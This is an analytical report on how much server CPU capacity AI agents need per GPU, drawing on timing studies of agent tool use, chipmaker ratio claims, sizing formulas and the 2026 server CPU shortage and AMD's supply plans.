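In TraceLab, users' pauses took up 92.3% of session time, tools 4.8% and the model 3.3%. Between the user's message and the agent's answer, tools took 59.8% of the time and the model 41.0%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time.

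Tools take either 4.7% or 59.8% of an agent's working time, depending on the study. Much of the gap comes from a few very long tool calls in TraceLab, which outweigh thousands of short ones and push the total time for tools above the total for the model. The median times per TraceLab request were 28.8 seconds for the model and 0.3 seconds for tools, so the model dominates a typical request there as much as it does in Copilot.

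Copilot's averages also suggest that tools take up a larger share of total time than the published 4.7%. An average turn had 7.6 tool calls, which took an average of 16.7 seconds each. That makes about 127 seconds of tool time in an average turn of 396 seconds, or nearly a third. The 4.7% figure probably describes a typical session. It is too low for planning how many CPUs to buy, which depends on total tool time.

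But the totals also include a lot of time when no CPU is computing anything for the agent. Codex has a tool that sends input to a running command, and agents often use it just to wait for the command to finish. This tool took 314.6 of the 418.1 hours in the Codex calls with full timing data. The command might have been using every CPU core, running an experiment on a GPU or waiting for a download. TraceLab's tool time also includes questions to the user and calls to sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of a job. A sub-agent spends much of its time on model calls, which run on GPUs.

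Starting a tool also takes time, and about 19% of those 418.1 hours fell outside the tools' own running time. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of that 19% was spent waiting for a person to approve a command. SyFI, the research group behind TraceLab, has since expanded the dataset to 8,058 sessions and added a breakdown of terminal commands, which could help separate computing time from waiting time.

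A figure of 42% is also attributed to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. It does not appear in the IEEE Spectrum article on agents and CPUs or in SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, which describes 393 of the firm's own Claude Code traces and does not divide time between model and tools. Without an original source that defines what it is 42% of, the figure can't be compared with the measurements above.

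### From time to demand

Even a perfect measurement of tool time would not show how many CPUs agents need, because tools differ in how much CPU capacity they use. Two agents could each spend half their time on tools, with one waiting for websites on about a hundredth of a core and the other compiling a large program on 16 cores. The second would need about 1,600 times as much CPU capacity.

The relationship is easier to see as a formula. Suppose many agents run at once and share a group of GPUs. Then

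CPU cores in use per GPU = *c* × *b* × (*t*<sub>tool</sub> / *t*<sub>model</sub>),

where *t*<sub>tool</sub> and *t*<sub>model</sub> are the total times that agents spend on tools and on the model, *b* is the number of requests that one GPU handles at once, and *c* is the average number of data-centre cores that are busy for each agent while its tools run.

If *b* is 32 and *c* is 1, values chosen only for illustration, Copilot's published split of 4.7% to 85.4% gives about 1.8 cores per GPU, while TraceLab's 59.8% to 41.0% gives about 47. If TraceLab's tools spent most of their time waiting, so that *c* was 0.05, TraceLab's figure would fall to about 2.

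One GPU serves many agents, so even tools that take a small part of each agent's time can keep several cores busy, which supports Su's claim. Faster GPUs increase the number of busy cores, as they do in ordinary inference. But tools can account for a large share of latency and still add almost no CPU demand if *c* is close to zero, and neither Copilot nor TraceLab recorded how busy the cores were.

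For many coding agents, *c* may be zero in the data centre. The Copilot data came from Visual Studio and VS Code, which developers normally run on their own computers. When an agent there opens a file or builds a program, the work often happens on a laptop the developer already owned. Liu and colleagues note that tools can run either in the user's workspace or in an isolated sandbox, but they do not say how often each happens. Sales of more powerful laptops would also benefit AMD, but they would not explain a shortage of server CPUs.

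Agents that run in cloud sandboxes need server CPUs, and they may need more of them than their computing alone would require. Liu and colleagues estimated how long a sandbox would be idle between tool calls. The median gap was 5.8 seconds within a turn, while the model was working, and about four minutes between turns. If the operator reserves cores for each sandbox, no one else can use those cores during the gaps.

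Better software could recover some of this capacity. Liu and colleagues built a small program that predicts how long a user will be away. It correctly identified 86% to 90% of total idle time. An operator could use such predictions to put sandboxes to sleep between turns. The short gaps within a turn are harder to use, because stopping and restarting a sandbox can take longer than the gap.

Safety checks may add CPU work that is not counted in tool times. Souvik Kundu, an Intel researcher who co-wrote the revised paper, told IEEE Spectrum that rules for inspecting an agent's actions, and small models that judge its intentions, often run on CPUs. He gave no figure for how much work this involves.

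Chip companies tend to skip these distinctions. In the same article, AMD's Madhu Rangarajan said that seven of the eight stages in the agent pipelines AMD had tested needed only a CPU. But the number of stages is a poor measure of the amount of work. Half of the steps in the Copilot timeline above were tool calls, yet those with a recorded time added only about 2% to the total time.

In *Secret Agent CPU*, Bajarin (2026) uses his own model to estimate that GPUs sit idle for about 12% to 22% of inference time while agents use tools or wait for people. That would be plausible for a GPU serving a single agent, but a busy cloud service can fill most of these gaps with other users' requests if the GPU has enough memory for their KV caches.

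NVIDIA, which sells a server CPU for agents, makes a stronger case, though more for faster cores than for additional ones. An agent often cannot take its next step until the last tool has finished, so a faster core shortens the whole task. The Copilot data partly supports this. About 92% of total tool time fell outside any model call, so the agent was waiting during that time. A faster core would shorten a build or a test run, but it would not make a website reply or a person approve a command any sooner.

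### Agents on a shared cluster

Agents clearly use server CPUs on Harvard University's research cluster. Scientists there share more than 122,000 CPU cores and 2,000 GPUs, and they or their agents submit jobs to a common queue. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) studied the cluster's logs from 7 July to 1 August 2026 in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*.

People who ran coding agents were 19.5% of the observed users but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs, 29.1% of the CPU core-hours and 42.7% of the GPU-hours. A core-hour is one core reserved for one hour, so it measures hardware use much more directly than latency does.

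It is still hard to say how much of this use the agents caused. The core-hours cover entire scientific jobs, such as simulations and model training, as well as the tool calls that started them. Many of the scientists would have run similar jobs without an agent. Zheng and colleagues also warn that people who use agents differ from those who don't, and heavy users of computing may simply have adopted agents sooner.

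The mix of chips also fits poorly with the argument that agents shift demand towards CPUs. The agent users used only about 55% as many CPU core-hours per GPU-hour as everyone else. Perhaps many of them work on machine learning, which relies on GPUs whether a person or an agent submits the job.

The way agents worked suggests that they create some extra computing. They issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. About a third of their jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of people's jobs, and they cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. Zheng and colleagues interpret many of these short or cancelled jobs as trial runs, in which an agent starts a job, looks at the early output, changes something and tries again. The median time between submissions in such a loop was 16.3 minutes for agents and 30.1 minutes for people. Agents also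 worked through nights and weekends, so they could fit far more attempts into a week, on whichever chips the experiment needed.

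## How many CPUs does a data centre need for each GPU?

Chip companies usually answer this question with a CPU-to-GPU ratio, the number of CPUs installed for each GPU. According to techsoda1, Su said in Taipei that training racks had as many as eight GPUs for each CPU and that the two would "soon" come closer to balance. Two weeks earlier, Dan McNamara, who leads AMD's server business, gave figures for agents in AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026). Intel gave similar figures on its first-quarter earnings call, according to Tom's Hardware's *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying, driving intensifying shortages*. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* contains a forecast close to both companies' figures.

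| Source | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Su, in techsoda1 | 1 CPU to as many as 8 GPUs (training) | Balance "soon" |
| AMD | 1 CPU to 4–8 GPUs (chatbots) | Towards 1 to 1, sometimes more CPUs than GPUs |
| Intel, in Tom's Hardware | 1 to 8, tightening to 1 to 4 | Could reach 1 to 1 |
| TrendForce | 1 CPU to 4–8 GPUs | 1 CPU to 1–2 GPUs |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither AMD nor Intel shows how it arrived at a one-to-one ratio, and TrendForce supports its forecast with the 90.6% maximum from Raj and colleagues.

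Su's old ratio for training overlaps with McNamara's ratio for chatbots. By AMD's figures, the move from training to answering questions therefore need not have changed the ratio, and the increase comes from agents. Intel instead says, in Connected Social Media's white paper *The Rising CPU:GPU Ratio in AI Infrastructure*, that inference in general needs more CPUs per GPU than training does.

NVIDIA argues that operators should plan for the number of user sessions a group of CPUs can complete, not for a number of cores. This measure suits NVIDIA, whose server CPU has far fewer cores than AMD's largest, but it is also closer to what a customer pays for.

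### What the ratio counts

The figures for chatbots count only the host CPUs inside GPU servers, while the figures for agents cover a whole site. McNamara warns customers that a one-to-one ratio doesn't mean they should put more CPUs into their GPU servers. He expects them to buy separate racks of CPUs to run the agents' tools, while the GPU racks stay much as they are. Intel also distinguishes the host CPU in an Nvidia server from the separate CPU infrastructure that agents need.

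The ratio of CPUs to GPUs across a whole data centre depends on which CPUs one counts. Suppose an agent looks up an order in a database that a shop has run for ten years. The database server is now doing work for an agent, but the shop didn't buy it for that purpose. Counting all such servers would raise the ratio even if AMD received no new orders.

The ratio of chips is also a poor measure of computing power, because some CPUs have many more cores than others. The footnotes to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), a press release from July, describe a test server with eight GPUs and two 48-core CPUs. That is one CPU to four GPUs, or 12 cores per GPU. Helios, the AI rack that AMD launched the same day, has 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs, which is again one to four. AMD's largest new CPU has 256 cores, so a Helios rack could have up to 64 cores per GPU, more than five times as many as the test server.

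Constantin reported that Mark Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, cited a figure of roughly four times the CPU work for today's agents. Four times the test server's 12 cores per GPU would be 48, and larger chips could supply that many cores without increasing the number of chips.

Arm, which designs CPUs and began selling its own in 2026, estimates that a traditional AI data centre needs about 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt and that one built for agents will need 120 million, according to TrendForce. Arm's new CPU has 136 cores and a rated power of 300 watts. If both data centres used only this chip, CPUs would take about 7% of the power in the traditional one and 26% in the one built for agents. This would leave less power for GPUs, so the number of cores per GPU would rise about fivefold, while the number per gigawatt would rise fourfold.

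### A sizing formula

An operator can estimate the number of CPUs from the work that agents create:

CPUs needed = tool calls per second × busy core-seconds per call ÷ target utilisation ÷ cores per CPU

A busy core-second is one core computing for one second. A call that keeps four cores busy for half a second uses two core-seconds. Waiting time and calls that run on the user's own computer don't count. Multiplying the first two terms gives the average number of busy cores.

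Target utilisation is the share of time the operator wants the cores to be busy. It has to be well below 100% because calls arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue model, with one server and random arrivals, the average time to finish a job is its computing time divided by (1 − utilisation), so a job takes on average twice its computing time at 50% utilisation and ten times at 90%.

Take a server with eight GPUs whose agents make 100 tool calls a second, with 256-core CPUs and a target of 50%. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. If a call uses 2 core-seconds, then

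100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 256 ≈ 1.6 CPUs.

If it uses 10 core-seconds, the result is about 7.8. The first result works out to one CPU for every five GPUs, and the second is almost exactly AMD's one-to-one ratio. Both ratios exclude the host CPUs.

The second result, about one of the largest CPUs for each GPU, would be expensive. At Chung and colleagues' cloud prices, 16 virtual CPUs cost about 1.5% as much as a server with eight H100 GPUs. If one virtual CPU corresponds to one core, 7.8 of the largest CPUs would cost nearly twice as much per hour as the GPU server. This comparison is rough because cloud prices include memory and the provider's profit, so the figure would differ for a company buying its own hardware.

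### How realistic are those inputs?

One hundred tool calls a second is a lot for a server with eight GPUs. In the GitHub Copilot data, a typical model call takes 5.3 seconds and leads to about one tool call. To produce 100 tool calls a second, the server would need about 530 model calls in progress at once, or 66 per GPU.

GPU memory would limit how many long conversations could run at once. At Luo's figure of about 12 gigabytes of KV cache for 100,000 tokens, eight of his GPUs could hold the model and about 109 conversations of that length, enough for roughly 20 tool calls a second. Agents with shorter prompts or smaller models could make many more.

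The number of tool calls per model call also varies. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 118,274 tool calls for 64,924 model calls in tests of ten agent applications, or about 1.8 tool calls per model call. At that ratio, the same eight GPUs would trigger about 37 tool calls a second.

Measurements of core-seconds are scarcer. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how busy agents' tools kept the CPU of a cloud machine. The coding agents used an average of 22% of one core over a whole task. In the longest of the three coding benchmarks, a task took 95.4 seconds and 36.9 rounds of model call and tool use. That works out at roughly 0.6 core-seconds a round, though the estimate is rough because the 22% is an average across all three benchmarks.

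A Brown University study, *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026), gives an upper limit on CPU time for another set of coding tasks. The researchers gave an agent a single core of a fast desktop CPU. Excluding the time the model took, each task lasted 25 seconds on average, so the agent used at most 25 core-seconds on an average task. A task usually includes several tool calls.

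With these lower inputs, the formula gives far fewer CPUs for the eight GPUs:

| Busy core-seconds per call | CPUs at 100 calls a second | CPUs at 20 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 1.6 |

A few heavy calls could greatly raise the average CPU time per call, though. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, a software installation task had sole use of 16 logical CPUs for 54 seconds. (A logical CPU is what the operating system treats as a core. Many physical cores appear as two.) If all 16 were busy throughout, the task used 864 CPU-seconds. If 49 calls in 50 take 0.6 core-seconds and the fiftieth is a build that occupies 16 cores for half a minute, the average rises to about 10 core-seconds. A one-to-one ratio is therefore plausible for a service whose agents often compile large programs, but much too high for one whose agents mostly read files.

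A server may reach the limits of its disk or memory before it runs out of cores. In one of Choi and colleagues' coding benchmarks, the disk was already writing at almost its maximum speed at the lowest request rate, so more cores would have helped little. Chang and colleagues found that a sandbox's peak memory use was about 0.8 gigabytes in the median session but reached 28 gigabytes during some builds. An operator might have to buy another server for its memory while many of the cores in existing servers are idle.

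### The cost of reserved cores

The formula assumes that a core can move to another agent's work as soon as a tool finishes. But according to *TenonAgent* (2026), sandboxes commonly keep their allocation of CPU and memory for the whole job, although tools use that allocation in short bursts.

If the illustrative server has 530 agents waiting for the model and each sandbox reserves two cores, the operator needs 1,060 cores, or about four CPUs, even if the tools compute nothing. Chang and colleagues' records of 35,037 sessions in one day, from a coding agent in commercial use, suggest that the real number could be higher. The median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running either the model or tools. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and the sandbox stayed allocated throughout. If the 530 active agents were only 20% of all open sessions, there would be 2,650 sandboxes, which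 would reserve about 21 CPUs, or more than two per GPU.

High ratios can therefore come from how operators reserve cores as well as from computing. Sharing cores slows agents down, however. Chang and colleagues ran the same installation task in eight sandboxes at once. With 16 logical CPUs reserved for each sandbox, the task took 54 seconds on average. When all eight shared the same 128, it took 66 seconds, 22% longer. For sessions that are inactive most of the time, that seems a small slowdown in exchange for needing far fewer cores.

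### More cores or faster cores?

Adiletta and colleagues studied which CPU features matter most for an agent. They recorded a model's responses to 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and replayed them on an Intel desktop CPU with a simulated delay for the GPU. Replaying the responses made the agent take the same actions in every test.

Going from one core to four made the median task only 1.03 to 1.05 times as fast, and going from four to eight brought almost no further gain. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made it 1.15 times as fast, whereas a task that only computed should have become about 2.2 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, only about a quarter of the time outside the model sped up with the clock. Faster memory also made little difference, so the task probably spent much of the remaining time waiting, for example for a disk or a download.

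These results only partly support NVIDIA's argument for faster cores. A higher clock speed helped only slightly more than additional cores. It helped more when eight agents ran at once, making the median task 1.34 times as fast.

Eight agents also slowed each other down, even with a core each. Their median task took 13.4 seconds outside the model, compared with 11.1 for a single agent, probably because the cores shared a cache and a path to memory. Eight cores did the work of about 6.6. An operator who measures core-seconds with one agent would need to add about a fifth to estimate the figure for a full machine, although a server CPU may behave differently from this desktop one.

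Choi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they started a new task every two seconds, giving the tools eight cores instead of two could make an agent 13 times as fast.

| Task | Speedup from 2 to 8 cores |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from a local copy of Wikipedia | 13.0 |
| Fixing software | 1.88 |
| Searching the web | 1.04 |

Four times as many cores can do at most about four times as much computing, so most of the 13-fold gain must have come from shorter waits. Two cores could not keep up with the searches, so work piled up. The utilisation term in the formula allows for this effect. Adiletta and colleagues gave one agent more cores than it could use, while Choi and colleagues added cores to an overloaded machine. The web searches gained almost nothing because they spent most of their time waiting for other companies' servers.

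The benefit of extra CPU cores for fixing software also depended on how quickly the model responded. When Choi and colleagues made the model's responses take three times as long, the speedup from extra cores fell from 1.88 to 1.09, because fewer agents ran tools at once. Faster GPUs shorten response times, which increases the benefit of extra cores.

### Doing more with the same chips

Operators can avoid buying some CPUs by scheduling work better. Choi and colleagues sped up the Wikipedia task by an average of 3.2 times, without adding any cores, by running no more searches at once than there were cores. The same rule made software repair take 2.8 times as long, because those jobs had to wait for no benefit, so a scheduler has to treat different kinds of work differently.

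Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026) describes a study by Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin, who looked for waste in a commercial cloud. CPUs did little for long periods, then became very busy when tools ran. One test job alternated between 580 model calls and 552 tool calls, and either the CPUs or the GPUs could briefly delay the other even though both had spare capacity on average.

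Their server design, Agora, lends idle cores to other programs and takes them back when agents need them. It also places more agents on each GPU. CPU utilisation rose by about 30%. If that means from 50% to 65%, an operator who could fill the extra capacity with agents would need 6.0 CPUs in the heavier example instead of 7.8. Agora fills it with other work, however, so companies benefit if they have such work to run.

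Agora also freed about a third of the GPUs, which raises the ratio of CPUs to GPUs without adding any CPUs. A server with two CPUs and eight GPUs has one CPU for every four GPUs. If the same work needs only two-thirds as many GPUs, the ratio becomes one to 2.7. A rising ratio therefore doesn't prove that demand for CPUs is rising.

*SwarmX* (Huang, Wenhao Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for much larger systems. It uses small neural networks to predict how long a request will take and which models it will call, then uses those predictions to route the request and set how many copies of each model to run. In tests at the Chinese internet company Tencent, on 880 GPUs and more than a million CPU cores, it handled up to twice as many requests as the previous scheduler within the same time limit. If that gain applied equally to CPUs and GPUs, Tencent could do the same work with as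 few as half of each, and the ratio between them would stay the same.

Those figures come to more than 1,100 cores per GPU, but they are poor evidence of how many cores agents need. The commercial workloads consisted of reading text in videos, converting video files and analysing content. Huang and colleagues tested coding agents separately, on a 128-GPU cluster. Their paper also gives the number of cores as "over one million" in some places and "several million" in another.

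Some of the agents' control work might move to GPUs. *Ready Cohorts* (Chen, 2026) simulated 100,000 active sessions and found that 43% of the small decisions between model and tool calls could form batches large enough to suit a GPU. The paper did not measure how many CPUs this would save, and the tools would still run on CPUs.

### Helios and Helion

AMD now sells racks at both ends of the range. Helios, its GPU rack, has one CPU for every four GPUs. In October 2026 Su presented Helion, a rack for agent workloads, at a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Helion can have more than 32,000 cores and up to 32 GPUs, according to 凤凰网's *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”，CPU市场需求将爆发式增长* (2026) ("AMD's Lisa Su: 2026 will be the 'first year of AI inference', and CPU demand will grow explosively"). That is about 1,000 cores per GPU. If AMD builds it with 256-core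 CPUs, the rack would have around 128 CPUs.

| | Helios | Helion |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | Up to 32 |
| CPUs | 18 | About 128, if each has 256 cores |
| CPUs per GPU | 0.25 | About 4 |
| Cores per GPU | Up to 64 | About 1,000 |

Helios uses the MI455X, AMD's fastest GPU for AI, while Helion uses the MI350P, a card that AMD designed to fit into existing servers. The MI350P is slower, so it answers fewer requests and triggers fewer tool calls. Helion's surplus of CPU capacity is therefore even larger than one would expect from the ratios, and the rack makes most sense as a source of CPUs for GPUs in other racks.

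At 50% utilisation, 128 of these CPUs provide about 16,400 busy cores. By the sizing formula, at the illustrative rate of 100 calls a second for every eight GPUs, one Helion could run the tools for about 650 GPUs, or nine Helios racks, if each call used 2 core-seconds. At 10 core-seconds a call, it could serve about 130 GPUs, or fewer than two racks.

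## Why were CPUs scarce in 2026, and who supplies them?

Operators may not be able to buy all the CPUs their agents need. Chipmakers decide how many to produce months before delivery, and Intel and AMD both planned for less demand than they got. Agents were only one cause of the resulting shortage, and some of the first chips to run short had no connection to agents.

### From order to server

AMD designs chips but has no factories to make them. It books capacity several quarters ahead at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Intel makes most of its server CPUs itself, but it has to buy machines and plan production just as early. A server CPU then goes through four stages:

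1. Wafer production. A factory builds many copies of a chip at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For an advanced chip this usually takes three months or more.
2. Packaging. Advanced packaging joins the smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, that make up a large server CPU.
3. Mounting on a substrate. The substrate is a small, dense circuit board that connects the silicon to the server's motherboard.
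4. Building the server. A server maker adds memory, storage, network cards and power supplies.

A chipmaker can ship only as many CPUs as its scarcest input allows. If AMD has enough wafers for 120,000 CPUs, enough packaging for 110,000 and enough substrates for 100,000, it can ship 100,000, and more wafers would not increase that number.

Supply also depends on the wafer factory's yield and cycle time. Yield is the share of chips that work. If it rises from 60% to 75%, the same machines produce 25% more usable chips. Cycle time is how long a wafer spends in the factory, so it determines how soon customers benefit from any change.

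The AI boom raised demand for CPUs, while AI accelerators took some of the manufacturing capacity needed to make them. TrendForce's *Server CPU Prices Up as Much as 20% Since March* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, lists Intel's and AMD's mainstream CPUs, Nvidia's Vera CPU and AI ASICs as users of the 3-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a generation once it reaches the planned size, but it was making an exception for this one. A Reuters report carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*, adds that TSMC gave priority to AI chips, which left limited capacity for CPUs.

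### The shortage, month by month

- **Second half of 2025.** Some high-end models of Xeon, Intel's server CPU, became scarce, as did some basic PC chips, according to Yang (2026), in *Intel confirms CPU price rises amid supply constraints, raising global hardware costs*.
- **February 2026.** Intel warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months and rationed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, as RTÉ reported. Waits for some AMD products reached eight to ten weeks. Intel's server prices in China had generally risen by more than 10%.
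- **March.** Yang, citing Nikkei Asia, put the average wait for a CPU at eight to twelve weeks, up from one or two. Lenovo executives spoke of up to six months for certain data centre products.
- **April.** Server CPU prices had risen 10% to 20% since March, and consumer CPU prices 5% to 10%, according to TrendForce. AMD reportedly planned two increases, adding up to about 16% or 17% by the third quarter.
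- **May.** Su called the market tight.
- **July.** The server maker Inventec expected supply gaps to widen and possibly reduce shipments, according to Lee (2026), in *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*. Chinese cloud and internet companies were under pressure to sign long-term supply commitments, as Hsiao (2026), in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*, reported.
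- **October.** Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he was "disappointed" that Intel had not met demand in the third quarter. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, covered his remarks for the trade magazine CRN.

Much of this is second-hand, with one outlet quoting another that quotes unnamed suppliers, and the longest reported waits come mainly from China. But Intel itself confirmed that it had raised prices and had too few chips. The shortage lengthened waits much more than it raised prices. Intel said in March that its price increases were far smaller than those for memory chips.

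Su said that six or twelve months earlier "nobody was talking about CPU shortages" (Chang and LaMattina, *AMD's Lisa Su Highlights Taiwan's Role in Chip Designer's Strategy*). That was a slight exaggeration, because some Intel Xeons were already hard to get six months before she spoke.

Zuhair, in *AMD & Intel Are Reportedly Considering to Raise Server CPU Prices*, relays an estimate from the investment bank KeyBanc that AMD and Intel had already sold out of server CPUs for the year, meaning that orders covered all their planned output. Customers still received chips, and both companies later found ways to make more.

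### Causes other than agents

Production problems at Intel's factories are the clearest of the other causes. In February, the longest wait for an Intel Xeon was about three times the wait for the affected AMD products. Many customers can use either company's CPUs, so strong demand alone should have produced similar waits at both. RTÉ attributes Intel's problems to persistently low yields.

Eight months later, Tan still said the yield and cycle time of Intel 3, one of the company's newer manufacturing processes, were limiting supply. He also cited an industry-wide shortage of the substrates that Intel's packaging method needs. In October an explosion at an Intel factory in Israel killed two workers and shut the plant. Tan expected the shutdown, which was unrelated to AI demand, to reduce shipments of older, 10-nanometre server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

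GPU sales explain another part of the shortage. Lenovo's executives blamed their six-month waits on a surge in orders for GPU servers. This supports Su's broad claim that AI is raising demand for CPUs, but it doesn't show which use of AI is responsible, because a GPU server needs host CPUs whether it runs training, chat or agents.

Memory shortages first raised demand for CPUs, then reduced it. A distributor told Reuters that when memory prices began to rise in China in late 2025, customers bought CPUs early to complete their servers before memory became even more expensive. Once memory was scarce, companies that couldn't get enough of it had less use for additional CPUs.

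Long waits can also create orders by themselves. A buyer needs enough CPUs on order to cover its use until the next delivery:

CPUs on order = CPUs used per week × weeks of waiting.

A company that uses 25 CPUs a week needs 50 on order when delivery takes two weeks, and 250 when it takes ten. The extra 200 are about 15% of a year's purchases, although the company is using no more CPUs than before. If most buyers do this at once, manufacturers see a one-time jump in orders, and orders fall when delivery times shorten again.

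No one has published a measurement of how much of this happened in 2026, but buyers were behaving as expected in a shortage. A supply-chain source told Lee that some companies avoided talking about their shortages in case suppliers sent the parts elsewhere. Long-term commitments like those in China reduce the seller's risk of phantom orders, because the buyer can't easily cancel, but they also encourage buyers to reserve more than they are sure they need.

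Replacing old servers probably contributed to the shortage too, though the evidence is thinner. Zuhair reports that the largest cloud companies wanted to move to newer CPUs. Intel told Reuters that AI adoption had increased demand for "traditional compute", which suggests that companies were buying ordinary servers as well as AI machines. For example, an operator might replace ten old servers with three new ones to free electricity for GPUs. AI would have caused that purchase even if no agents ran on the new CPUs.

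The best evidence that agents are raising demand for CPUs comes from November, when Su said that cloud providers had added significant capacity on EPYC, AMD's line of server CPUs, for personal and business agents. Her example was Meta's Muse agent, which more than 10 million people activated in its first six weeks, according to the translated call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) ("AI computing power explodes: AMD's earnings call"). Such an agent works largely in the cloud, so it is more likely to need server CPUs than a coding agent that runs its tools on a programmer's laptop. Su did not say how many CPUs these agents used.

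A senior executive at an American company that assembles systems with Intel's chips told Martin he had not seen the shortages Intel described. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had enough CPUs set aside for ordinary businesses, while the hyperscalers asked for everything Intel had. His own customers were not yet building data centres for autonomous agents. The strongest demand in late 2026 therefore seems to have come from a few very large buyers, which also run the most agents.

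Agents probably prolonged a shortage that would otherwise have eased. Intel expected the pressure to peak around the end of March 2026 and supply to improve from the second quarter. Its supply improved, and in October Tan said he was pleased with the progress, but demand had grown faster.

### AMD's $10 billion plan for Taiwan

The day before Su spoke at the summit, AMD (2026) announced more than $10 billion in "investments across the Taiwan ecosystem". *Lisa Su's Taiwan Trip* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, calls it a long-term co-investment plan, and Su told reporters that AMD was investing together with its partners. Neither she nor the announcement specified AMD's share.

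The period is also vague. According to Lee and Blanchard, Su spoke of securing capacity for 2026 and beyond, "including through 2029". If the $10 billion covers those four years evenly, it comes to about $2.5 billion a year. She said the money would go to advanced packaging, substrates and manufacturing whole racks, for which partners first need land and buildings. Most of the money can't have helped customers who were short of CPUs in May 2026.

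The plan eases constraints at stages 2 to 4 of production but not at stage 1, because it does not pay for wafer factories. Some of the money supports GPUs. AMD presented the investment as a way to expand AI infrastructure in general, and several of the partners it named, including Wiwynn and Wistron, build the Helios GPU racks.

### Packaging outside TSMC

The part of the plan most relevant to CPUs is a packaging method called Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB). Chiplets exchange data through thousands of very fine wires. TSMC's CoWoS method places the chiplets side by side on a shared layer that contains this wiring, while EFB uses small bridges that provide it only where neighbouring chiplets meet.

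AMD is developing EFB with ASE and SPIL, two related Taiwanese packaging companies, for its new Venice CPU. It has also qualified a version from another company, PTI, that uses large panels instead of round wafers. Rectangular packages waste less space at the edges of a panel, and a panel can hold more of them, so each package should cost less.

Accounts of AMD's motives conflict. DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who said that CoWoS capacity was still tight and that AMD had only limited access to it. Su said on the same trip that she was satisfied with AMD's CoWoS supply. Both accounts could be right if AMD had enough CoWoS capacity for its GPUs partly because it planned to package its CPUs elsewhere.

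AMD was also looking for capacity outside Taiwan. In March it signed a preliminary agreement with Samsung that covers memory and a possible manufacturing partnership. Two days before the summit, Su attended the opening of the second phase of a packaging plant that AMD runs with a Chinese partner in Suzhou, China.

### Venice

AMD (2026) announced on 21 May that it was increasing production of Venice, its sixth-generation EPYC CPU, at TSMC in Taiwan and planned to make the chip at TSMC's Arizona factory later. AMD calls Venice the first high-performance computing chip to reach this stage on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Venice therefore avoids the crowded 3-nanometre lines, but AMD's latest GPUs also contain 2-nanometre silicon, so the company still has to divide its wafers between CPUs and GPUs.

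TweakTown's *AMD confirms production ramp of its EPYC 'Venice' server CPUs* reports that Venice has up to 256 cores, up from 192 in the previous generation, and twice the memory bandwidth. By AMD's figures, it delivers 70% more performance. The new process explains only a small part of that gain, because TSMC promises just 10% to 15% more speed at the same power, according to Wccftech's *AMD’s EPYC Venice Becomes Industry’s First 2nm HPC CPU* (2026). A third more cores, each running 15% faster, would give about 53% more performance. The rest would have to come from better cores, faster memory or higher power consumption.

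The path from production to use shows how slowly new supply arrives:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Production increases at TSMC |
| July 2026 | AMD launches the chip |
| Third quarter of 2026 | First paid shipments |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | First servers from computer makers |
| Early 2027 | Cloud customers can rent it |

*AMD redraws server chip strategy as AI workloads evolve* (Chen, 2026) reports the July launch, and *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports the later stages. AMD therefore had to meet demand for most of 2026 with more of its previous generation, Turin.

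A follow-on called Verano will also use the 2-nanometre process. It will support LPDDR, a lower-power type of memory developed for phones. AMD intends Verano for data centres where electricity limits how many servers can run.

### Did supply rise every quarter?

AMD (2026) said in early May, with its first-quarter results, that server growth would speed up as it increased supply. Later that month, Su promised more supply in every quarter of 2026 and significantly more in 2027.

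AMD doesn't publish the number of server CPUs it ships, but its sales give a rough check, and they grew too much for price rises alone to explain. In the third quarter, its server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled from a year earlier. Even if prices had risen by the planned 17%, shipping more CPUs, more expensive models or both must have raised sales by at least 70%. The changes from quarter to quarter are less certain.

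Shipments across the whole industry grew more slowly. In the same quarter, shipments of x86 server CPUs, the type that Intel and AMD make, rose 20% from a year earlier to a record, according to Mercury Research figures in Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. Buyers were short of CPUs even though the industry was supplying more than ever.

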